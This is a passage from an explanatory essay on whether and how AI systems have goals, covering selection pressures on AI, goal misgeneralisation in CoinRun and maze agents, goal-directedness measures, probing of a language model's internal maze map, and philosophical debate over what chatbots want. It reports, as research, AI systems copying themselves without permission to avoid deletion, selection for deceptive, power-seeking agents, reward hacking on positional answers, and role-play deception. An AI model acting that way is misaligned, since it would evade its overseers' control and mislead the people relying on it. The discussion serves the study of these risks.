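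A checker of this kind would partly avoid the problem that Amdahl's law creates for human supervisors. In the trading example, suppose a program replaces the supervisor and takes 0.1 seconds to check each trade. Each trade then takes 0.2 seconds in total instead of 1.1. The owner could still double the speed by removing the checker, but would gain much less than by removing a person.

By late 2026, the market had largely gone the way Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Fortnow criticised, describes how hard companies were pushing agents in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft built its developer conference around them. Models can work through long tasks without a person approving each step. In November 2026 the research organisation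 METR reported that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

Karnofsky expected tools to be the default form of advanced AI, but in programming, at least, they no longer are. Drexler's picture of narrow services also fits less well now that a single model can translate a letter, plan a journey and write code. The argument about specialisation has held up better because it concerns where a system's abilities come from, not what people do with them. The spread of agents doesn't refute Bengio's proposal, which is not a forecast, but it does suggest that developers would need some reason besides demand to build a Scientist AI, such as a legal duty to have agents checked.

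### What do markets breed?

Even if buyers prefer agents to tools, the agents could have many different goals. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will favour selfish agents. AI systems vary, some spread more than others, and new systems inherit features from old ones, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which usually produces creatures that put their own survival first. Hendrycks expected companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to the most effective agents, which he thought would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

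Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that this argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions also hold for dogs. Breeders have killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient as a result. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so meeting them doesn't determine whether the survivors will be selfish. Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if the selection is blind, as it is in the wild.

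Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using "Darwinian spaces", an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He places a population on several scales that measure how closely it resembles the standard cases of natural selection, rather than asking whether it evolves by natural selection. In a standard case, offspring inherit traits only from their parents, and change comes in small steps. AI developers, by contrast, copy ideas from rivals and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, they have some idea of what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep.

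Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. People decided to develop and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself and outcompeting its rivals. Domesticated animals can still be dangerous. Some breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could do the same with AI.

Domestication also affects when the intentional stance is useful. Boudry and Friederich find it misleading to say that the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate people into breeding more of the dogs, because people's fondness for floppy ears already explains the breed's success. They think the same of the claim that simple AI systems manipulate people into copying them. That seems right for spaniels, whose ears appealed to tastes people already had, but it is less clear for a video feed, which can help form the tastes by which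 people later judge it.

Competition can even make a technology safer. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and its developers understand so little about how it works. But they point out that breeders knew nothing about DNA and still shaped animals as they wished. Breeding without that knowledge was also risky, and new varieties of potato often turned out to be poisonous.

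Hendrycks still has a point here, because people who control which systems survive can select for something they would not have chosen. They can only select by what they notice or measure. Krueger and colleagues controlled every copy in their simulated news feed and judged the recommenders by accuracy alone. Those recommenders were fully domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's definition, yet the process favoured the ones that changed their users.

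That case did not produce a machine that wanted to survive. Selection by people tends to produce systems that pursue whatever people measure, along with anything that reliably raises the measure. If the measure is how often customers come back, selection could favour a product that makes itself hard to give up, which could look a lot like self-preservation from the outside.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one kind of case. If AI systems began to copy themselves without permission and compete for money and computing time, they would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed in the wild. The systems that spread would be those best at getting resources and avoiding deletion, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Boudry and Friederich distinguish this from a future in which AI systems deliberately design their own successors, where people would also have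 lost control but selection would not be blind.

Domestication is also a matter of degree. Most house cats live with people who feed them, yet choose their own mates. In July 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It, two OpenAI researchers boasted of using their latest agent to train a better version of itself. A developer that approved every release but let the current model choose its successor's training data and tests would have about as much control over later models as cat owners have over their cats' offspring.

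## The agent in a maze: measuring a goal from behaviour and from inside

A developer who approves every new system still has to find out what each one pursues. It is hard to learn how to do this from a video feed, because nobody can rerun last year with the videos in a different order. In a maze, researchers can move the target, start again and see whether the agent goes to the new location.

### A mouse, some cheese and one choice

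MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's test into a numerical measure of how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it has a given goal. In their simplest example, a mouse can tell whether the cheese is to its left or its right, and it makes one move. Suppose it has faced this choice many times and has turned towards the cheese nine times in ten.

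An observer who knows nothing about the mouse gives each direction a probability of one half. An observer who thinks it wants cheese can treat it as a *noisy optimiser*, an agent that favours the better action but sometimes gets it wrong. If u(a) is the utility of turning one way and u(b) the utility of turning the other, a noisy optimiser chooses the first with probability

p(a) = e^(β × u(a)) / (e^(β × u(a)) + e^(β × u(b)))

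With more than two actions, the sum at the bottom has more terms. The number β stands for the mouse's reliability. At zero the mouse moves at random, and the higher β is, the more surely it takes the better action. The observer doesn't know how reliable the mouse is, so they try every value of β and keep the one that predicts its moves best. With n possible actions, the score is

goal-directedness = the largest value, over all β, of the average of [log₂ p(action taken) − log₂(1/n)]

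For this mouse, the best noisy optimiser also turns towards the cheese nine times in ten. Its prediction scores log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15, when the mouse turns towards the cheese, and log₂ 0.1, or about −3.32, when it turns away. The average is 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32), or about −0.47. Random guessing always scores −1, so the mouse's own score is the difference, 0.53 bits. A mouse that turned towards the cheese eight times in ten would score 0.28, one that always did would score 1, and one that moved at random would score 0.

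A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 1, because β can be negative. Always missing the cheese is no more likely to happen by chance than always finding it.

Scores add up over a series of decisions, so a mouse with ten such choices can reach 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the total as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is directed at the goal and not random. It doesn't measure how badly the mouse wants cheese, since even a starving mouse can't score above 1 bit if it has only a single choice.

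The triangle experiments compared each goal with a mechanical rule. This measure is a weaker test because it shows only whether the goal predicts behaviour better than random choice does. A thermostat that never made a mistake would get the full score, 1 bit per decision, even though a simple switching rule predicts its behaviour just as well.

### The coin at the end of the level

The score also depends on the environments in which the agent is observed. CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it, with a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. In every training level, the character started on the left and the coin lay at the far right, beside a wall. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. On these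 levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" would have received the same goal-directedness score.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It often hit the coin anyway because it was in the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

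This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. An agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The reward was correct throughout, but training can only strengthen what an agent does on the way to a reward, and in these levels the agent always had to run right to reach it.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. Rohin Shah and others repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests a more systematic remedy, a training method that searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. For an agent that runs right, these include levels with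 the coin in an unusual place. In grid worlds, this method made agents less likely to pursue the wrong goal than training on random levels did, although it did not always find the ideal policy.

Even "go to the right-hand end" was ambiguous. The CoinRun agent had a "critic", which estimated how much reward was coming, and an "actor", which chose the moves. The critic's estimates were highest beside the end wall, and about the same with or without a coin there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and every time kept going right, through the wall and away from the place its critic rated highest. A representationalist who took the critic's estimate for the agent's desire would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

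The same problem can affect what an agent looks for as well as where it goes. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, so it had apparently learned to look for yellow. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape tended to matter more than colour in its mazes, so there is no simple rule about which feature an agent will learn. A language model can learn the wrong feature too. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every training question was option A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

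Brown and Young's results are encouraging for anyone who can run more tests. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then had each agent choose between 276 pairs of objects, most of which it had never met in training. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a single score. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents were therefore fairly consistent in unfamiliar mazes, even though their training had not rewarded such consistency. Many of the agents trained in two stages also still favoured features of their first object, which an observer who knew only the latest reward would have missed.

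Watching an agent only in its training environment can't replace such tests. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a general proof that if two goals fit equally well there, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that a similar problem remains even when the observer knows what the agent wants. The paper imagines a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each one works. Its patients then start taking another drug that changes their blood pressure. Two sets of beliefs about the role of blood pressure would fit everything the AI has done so far, but they now favour opposite treatments. In other cases, the observer can at least rule out some of the agent's options.

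### Unwilling or unable?

An agent that fails to reach the cheese may not want it, or may not be able to get there. Langosco and colleagues used the agent-versus-device comparison to tell some of these failures apart. One simulated agent walked efficiently to the place where its target had been in training, and the method gave a 99.99% probability that it was an agent. The probability was about 7% for another, which had memorised one route and moved at random when it started from somewhere else. The comparison can identify an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, but an agent that wanted the target and navigated very badly would probably also look like a device.

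Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, took account of ability by testing it separately. They defined a model's goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each measurement was unreliable. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only job. They simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully while building. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the model's measuring skills would allow 17, and its tower reaches 16. Its goal-directedness score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model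 with poor measuring skills could still score 1 by making full use of them.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even though its output said it should probably take several measurements. Urging a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

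These results don't show that the models lacked goals. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far each model pursued the goal in its instructions, and developers may have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly. A model that stopped measuring early might have been pursuing one of those goals instead. The method also works only for tasks that divide into parts, and it assumes that the model understands how the parts fit together. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood this.

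### A maze without cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, objected to MacDermott and colleagues' measure by changing the maze, first by removing the cheese. Every route is then equally good, so we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that is wandering. They inferred that the measure would count an agent as directed towards anything it can't influence.

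The formula gives the opposite result. If neither move makes any difference to the cheese, u(a) and u(b) are equal, and a noisy optimiser chooses at random whatever the value of β. The model then predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, so every mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote, but object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviour equally goal-directed. That seems harmless, because nothing a mouse does in a maze without cheese is evidence about whether it wants cheese. A score of 0 doesn't mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese, and the observer would have to put some back to find out.

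They next replaced the mouse with a stone, which never moves and so never departs from the best available strategy. The measure handles this case too, because a stone has only one "action" and log₂(1/1) is 0, so its score is 0.

Rajcic and Søgaard are less sure about a maze in which the mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it turns, because they think the answer depends on what counts as affecting the outcome. But if both moves lead to the same outcome with the same utility, the score is again 0. The score could be higher if the observer also cared how soon the mouse fell in, but that would be a different goal.

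Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is much stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops it being hungry, and it might or might not still go for the cheese if it could eat it only tomorrow. In a maze where cheese is the only food, many of these goals predict the same moves and get the same score.

The measure also tends to favour narrow goals. In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the region, up to four squares, the agent headed for the nearest part of it. Its score for the goal it had been given fell, because the task was easier and more policies would have succeeded. When the researchers used a program to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's moves, reaching only the nearest squares scored higher than the goal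 they had set.

At the extreme, any system that always responds in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of performing the actions it performs. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend measuring goals over outcomes in the world, leaving out the system's own actions. That excludes the emptiest goals but doesn't show whether a mouse is pursuing cheese in particular or food in general. An observer can test this by offering the mouse bread, although no finite series of tests will rule out every alternative. How much to test depends on which predictions the observer needs, and someone who wants to keep mice out of a pantry has little reason to find out which cheese they prefer.

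The objection about two mice is also at least partly right. Suppose they move at the same time and only one can have the cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one turns away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The observer can't work out the utility of each move without deciding what each mouse expects of the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If the second mouse has fixed habits, the observer can avoid this by treating it as part of the maze, but that won't work if both mice keep adapting to each other. Even when a goal is hard to measure, though, it can be easy to use in predicting behaviour. Poker players bluff constantly, and their opponents still do well to assume that they want to win.

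Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every score measures how well a system fits a particular model. MacDermott and colleagues also stress that their score depends on the outcomes the observer chooses to consider. But two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same score, as with the agent-versus-device comparison.

### A language model and a useless key

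In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent's behaviour and examined its internal representations. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has made public. It received a text map of a maze, with one symbol for each square, and chose one step at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible.

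The researchers used grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and six densities of wall, from open floor to a maze with no loops. They made ten grids of each kind and ran the model ten times on each grid. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its steps were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floor and got 66.6% of its steps right in the densest mazes. The model did worse as the route became harder to find, which looks more like limited ability than a lack of interest in the goal.

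They then reflected each grid, rotated it, flipped it along its diagonal, or exchanged the start and the goal. These changes do not lengthen the shortest route, and they did not significantly affect how often the model reached the goal or how many of its steps were right. An agent like the one in CoinRun, which had learned to go right, would have failed on the reflected grids. The results therefore favour the description "it wants to reach the goal square" over any description in which the goal depends on a direction.

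The model's behaviour was less clearly directed at the goal when the maze contained a key it didn't need. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Without the door, the key had no use. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them. Of the steps that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key on it in about two thirds of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in an identical maze without a key.

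Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The instructions may also have contributed, since they explained at length how to pick up keys and open doors. Langosco and colleagues had seen a similar habit in an agent rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. For GPT-OSS-20B, "it wants to reach the goal" still predicts well where a run will end, but it predicts the route less well when a key is nearby.

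### Looking for the goal inside

Researchers had already tried to detect goals from a network's activations, the numbers it produces as it processes an input. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained several versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. For some versions, the whole of each text counted towards the training score, and for others only one randomly chosen word or word fragment did. They expected scoring less of the text to correspond to more goal-directed behaviour. A separate program learned to use the activations to distinguish the versions, and it still worked to some extent on models trained with a different set of problems. These preliminary results show that the program could recognise how a model had been trained, but not that it could recognise what the model was trying to do.

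Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that this approach can work, because different networks can pursue the same goal by different means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A program given the networks' weights, the numbers fixed by training, did no better than guessing at which task each network had learned. Xu and Rivera's program, however, used activations. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, without any inner state that stands for cheese.

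Arghal and colleagues had the more modest aim of finding out what GPT-OSS-20B represented about its maze. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict what was on a given square from the square's coordinates and some of the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and about 76% of the time on 11 by 11 grids. The resulting map often missed walls, but it usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their real positions. A simpler probe, which could only take a weighted sum of the activations, was right 39% of the time.

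A map like this can help explain mistakes. If the goal is on the right but the model's own map has it on the left, a step left makes sense, though an observer who saw only the step might conclude that the model isn't pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's steps with the shortest routes on the real grid and on the map that the probe had recovered.

| Size of grid | Steps right on the real grid | Steps right on the recovered map | Share of wrong steps that were right on the recovered map |
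|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's wrong steps would have been right on the recovered map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many of its failures came from a faulty picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. That is plausible, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many wrong steps would also be right on a randomly blurred map. A step could be right by chance, since there are only four directions and often two are equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's steps at least as well as the recovered map at every size. The recovered map did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal,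 but this also gave each step more chances to count as right.

The model's activations also contained traces of a plan. Another probe used them to predict the model's next ten steps at once. After the model had written out its reasoning but before it answered, the probe predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% before the reasoning and 25% for a random guess. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful. The probe got all of the next five steps right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The map was harder to recover after the reasoning. The model may have been replacing a rough view of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

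A probe can find information that the rest of the network ignores, so these results don't prove that the model uses the map to choose its steps. To check, the researchers moved the agent or the goal in a grid and copied activations from one version to the other, much as others had done with Leela's chess positions. Copying from a single layer never changed the model's chosen step in 456 attempts. Copying from all layers at once did change it, but when the copied activations are those for the grid itself, this is close to giving the model a different maze.

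The probes also reveal more about what the model believes than about what it wants. The location of the goal square is a fact about the maze, and a model that didn't want to go there could represent it just as well. To connect that fact with a desire, an observer still has to watch where the model goes, or change its activations and see whether it goes somewhere else.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to cheese, which was always near the top right corner. Mini's team found eleven groups of activations that tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced these with activations from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's preferred move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the replacements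 came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. They could often send the mouse to another part of the maze by changing one activation out of 32,768. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must have been tracking it too.

Mini and colleagues' mouse went to the cheese in some mazes and to the empty corner where the cheese used to be in others, so it didn't have a single goal that held in every maze. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the junction, predicted its choice in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The nearer the cheese was, the more likely the mouse was to go for it. Saying that the mouse wants the cheese when the cheese is close, and otherwise the corner, is clumsy, but it predicts the mouse's behaviour better than either goal alone.

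## The chatbot: is there one set of goals behind the conversation?

In a maze, researchers choose the goal and can see whether the agent reaches it. With a chatbot, they have no single endpoint to check. It will help one person write a wedding speech and another write an attack on marriage, and if a third asks it to talk like a pirate, it will say it wants gold. In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman asked what lies behind this behavior. As interpretationists, they looked for the desires that would let an observer predict what ChatGPT does.

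In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) say that an interpretation of this kind has to predict accurately, predict a lot, and be simple enough to use. "ChatGPT wants to produce text" is simple and almost never wrong, but it predicts very little. A list of ChatGPT's replies to every possible message would predict a great deal, but it would be too long for anyone to write.

### Which ChatGPT?

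An observer first has to decide what the name "ChatGPT" refers to. It could refer to the model, the fixed set of numbers that training produced. But the same model can act as a pirate in one conversation and a tax adviser in another at once. Goldstein and Lederman think that no set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts the model's behaviour across all its conversations.

The hardware is no better a candidate for the agent, because a data centre in New York may process a user's first message, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while each machine also works on many other people's conversations. Most philosophers who have written on the question therefore favour something like the model as it runs in a single conversation. If a user mentions a nut allergy, an observer can expect the recipes later in that conversation to leave out nuts. Goldstein and Lederman also don't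 want to divide the system too finely, because an observer who treated every sentence as the work of a new agent could make any behaviour look consistent.

Some services switch models in the middle of a conversation, but the philosopher David Chalmers still counts the whole thread as one individual. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes such individuals as "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real beliefs and desires.

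Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks there is no lasting individual. The model runs once for each word or word fragment, and in his view little connects one run with the next except the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, 64,000 channels carry such results forward after only a hundred words or fragments. These results matter to whether a mind persists through the conversation, but they matter less for prediction because the same model could recompute them from the transcript.

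### Four answers and a bad business plan

People who say what a chatbot wants usually give one of four answers. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café whose rent would exceed any likely sales.

| Supposed goal | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|
| Predict the next word | Continue with whatever tends to follow such a message in its training text, perhaps another person's business plan |
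| Help the user | Point out the problem with the rent and suggest looking for a cheaper site |
| Win approval | Praise the plan, if people tend to reward praise |
| Play a character | Do what the character would do, so an adviser warns about the rent and a pirate suggests robbing the landlord |

In ordinary use, "it wants to help, within limits its developer set" predicts the chatbot's behavior better than any other description this short. Someone who knows only this can guess that the chatbot will translate a letter when asked, and will suggest another fix if its first repair to a broken spreadsheet fails. They can make such guesses even about requests that nobody has made before.

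The limits are harder to describe as goals. Developers train most chatbots to refuse some kinds of request. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, however, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that models vary widely in whether they reason about a request or react to its wording. An observer who thought a chatbot wanted to prevent harm would expect it to explain how to kill a frozen computer program, but a chatbot that reacts to the word "kill" might refuse.

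### Why "it only wants to predict text" is a mistake

In the first stage of its training, a language model learns only to predict existing text. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, the model sees "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and training adjusts the model's numbers to make "way" more probable. Many people conclude from this that prediction is all a chatbot really wants.

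This confuses what training selected for with what the trained system pursues, which can differ just as the kimu's pursuit of red differed from the avoidance of snorf. A system that wanted its predictions to come true would make the text easier to predict when it could. A chatbot could do this in a conversation, because its own words become part of the text it has to continue. It could write "ha ha ha" for ever, since each new "ha" would be almost certain, or ask users to recite the alphabet. Chatbots don't do this, and the first stage of training did not reward it, because the text was already complete and no prediction could change what came next.

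When a chatbot replies to the café owner, there is no correct next word to predict, as there was with Tolstoy's "way", because nobody has written the reply yet. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the software picks one. So "it predicts the next word" describes the form of a chatbot's output, just as "it chooses a legal move" describes the form of Leela's. Neither description helps much in guessing which word or move will come next.

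Later training also changes what the model produces. After the first stage alone, it might follow "What is the capital of Australia?" with "What is the capital of New Zealand?", because questions in its training text often came in lists. The finished chatbot answers "Canberra". One could still say that it is predicting the text a helpful assistant would write, but then the prediction depends on the idea of a helpful assistant.

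*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a model could also be called a mere number cruncher. People who call it a next-word predictor have chosen a higher-level description because it is more informative, and the same kind of reasoning supports describing it at a higher level still. The training task also doesn't determine which method the model learns, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasises. A model could learn to continue "17 × 24 =" with "408" by memorising the answer or by learning to multiply. Only a model that had learned to multiply would do well on problems missing from its training text.

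### A board that nobody described

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions for representing the world, which they drew from theories of representation. The conditions are that a system's internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they stand for, and come from a process of selection.

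Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The lists didn't describe the rules or the board, yet the model learned to produce mostly legal moves. There are too many possible games for it to have memorised them. Li and colleagues trained a probe to read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7%, or about one square per board.

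Li and colleagues also edited the model's activations to represent a piece as the other colour, and its moves changed to suit the altered board. So the model was using the information as well as storing it. Othello-GPT was trained on only one game, but Goldstein and Levinstein cite other studies in which language models represent colours and directions with roughly the right structure.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure about desires. Nearly every theory of belief and desire requires a system to have stable dispositions to act, as well as representations. A chatbot acts mostly by producing text, so they ask whether its actions are stable enough to be best explained as promoting a goal. They find it suggestive that language models playing games look as if they are carrying out a plan, but they conclude that the data do not settle the matter.

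*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more confident about language agents, programs that use a language model to act. It concludes that they have beliefs and desires on every viable version of interpretationism. Some versions may credit even a thermometer with beliefs, while others, like Dennett's, require the intentional stance to predict behavior better than the physical and design stances do. A chatbot meets this requirement more easily than a thermometer, because even its developers can't usually predict its replies from its code.

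Some philosophers doubt that researchers can identify a desire by looking for an internal state with the right role. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that such methods are too fragile unless researchers ground them in behaviour. For instance, a model trained to lose at Othello would need to represent the board, just as one trained to win would.

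### Which bat is in the window?

Some philosophers deny that chatbots have the intentions people ascribe to them, based on an argument about meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) start with a speaker named Sita, who sees something in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because what she meant depends on her intention, not on the most convenient interpretation.

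Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to language in general. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain, so the speaker's intention determines which convention applies. Sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and people could use them according to countless other conventions. They therefore hold that every meaningful use of a word requires intentions. They deny that language models have such intentions, partly because the models learn from text alone and so have no information about what words refer to. They conclude that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, though it seems meaningful and people can learn true things from it.

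*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that text can have meaning even if nothing intended it when it was produced. If the wind blows a page of a biography of Shakespeare into a photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. New sentences can also get their meaning from existing text. A simple program that swaps names at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but makes sense. Sensible output is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot wants or intends anything, since the chatbot might work like a library that recombines its books.

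Names that a chatbot invents are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose a chatbot draws three creatures out of keyboard characters, calls the middle one Brindlewick, and later mentions that Brindlewick has the longest tail. The name can't have borrowed its reference from earlier text, because nobody had used it for this creature before. Its reference would be easy to explain if the chatbot had intended to name the creature. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if interpretationism is true, this behaviour is evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. On that view, the models would not need consciousness or any particular internal state to have them.

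This argument won't persuade Hattiangadi and Schoubye if they think an intention is more than a pattern in behaviour. The two sides could still agree on what a chatbot will do. For example, a chatbot might write that a bat is stuck in the window. If an observer asks what to do and it recommends thick gloves and a call to a wildlife rescue centre, it will probably keep treating the bat as an animal. Interpretationists would call this consistency evidence of what the chatbot meant, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye could call it a useful pattern in meaningless text.

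*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes a position between them, arguing that chatbots produce meaningful text but may well lack the intention to communicate. The paper points to how developers train chatbots. People rate sample replies, and developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. The chatbot then learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. The scores are for particular pieces of text, not for getting a thought across, and they reflect the combined preferences of many raters rather than the attitudes of the current user.

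### Twenty questions and no object

A different account places the goals in a character. In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object at the start and answers every question with that object in mind. A chatbot can also answer the questions sensibly and reveal an object at the end. But if the user generates the final reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. It had never settled on one. An observer who thought that it had an object in mind would have wrongly expected the same answer each time. (A chatbot that writes private notes before it replies could choose an object in those notes and keep to it.)

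Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. If it plays a pirate who wants gold, the wish belongs to the pirate, as Macbeth's ambition belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to abilities. It holds that saying a language model can't do something means only that nobody has yet found a character, produced by that model, who can.

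Developers put a lot of work into one character, the helpful assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin describe a growing recognition that this character is central to how chatbots behave. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude according to a document that describes a character and its values. By default, the model produces what that character would write, so it can make sense to ask what a chatbot wants without first asking which character it is playing.

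Experiments suggest that a model's characters are more than a figure of speech. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, some also became hostile in conversations unrelated to programming. A bad coding habit alone would not explain this change. Beckmann and Butlin interpret it as a shift to an "evil" persona. Other researchers have found directions in a model's activations, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits. An observer may therefore predict many separate behaviours by identifying one character.

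Role-play makes it harder to tell whether an act serves a goal. Researchers often get a chatbot to deceive by putting it in a story where its character has a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that this shows the chatbot trying to make anyone believe something false, because it may just be following an instruction to write fiction.

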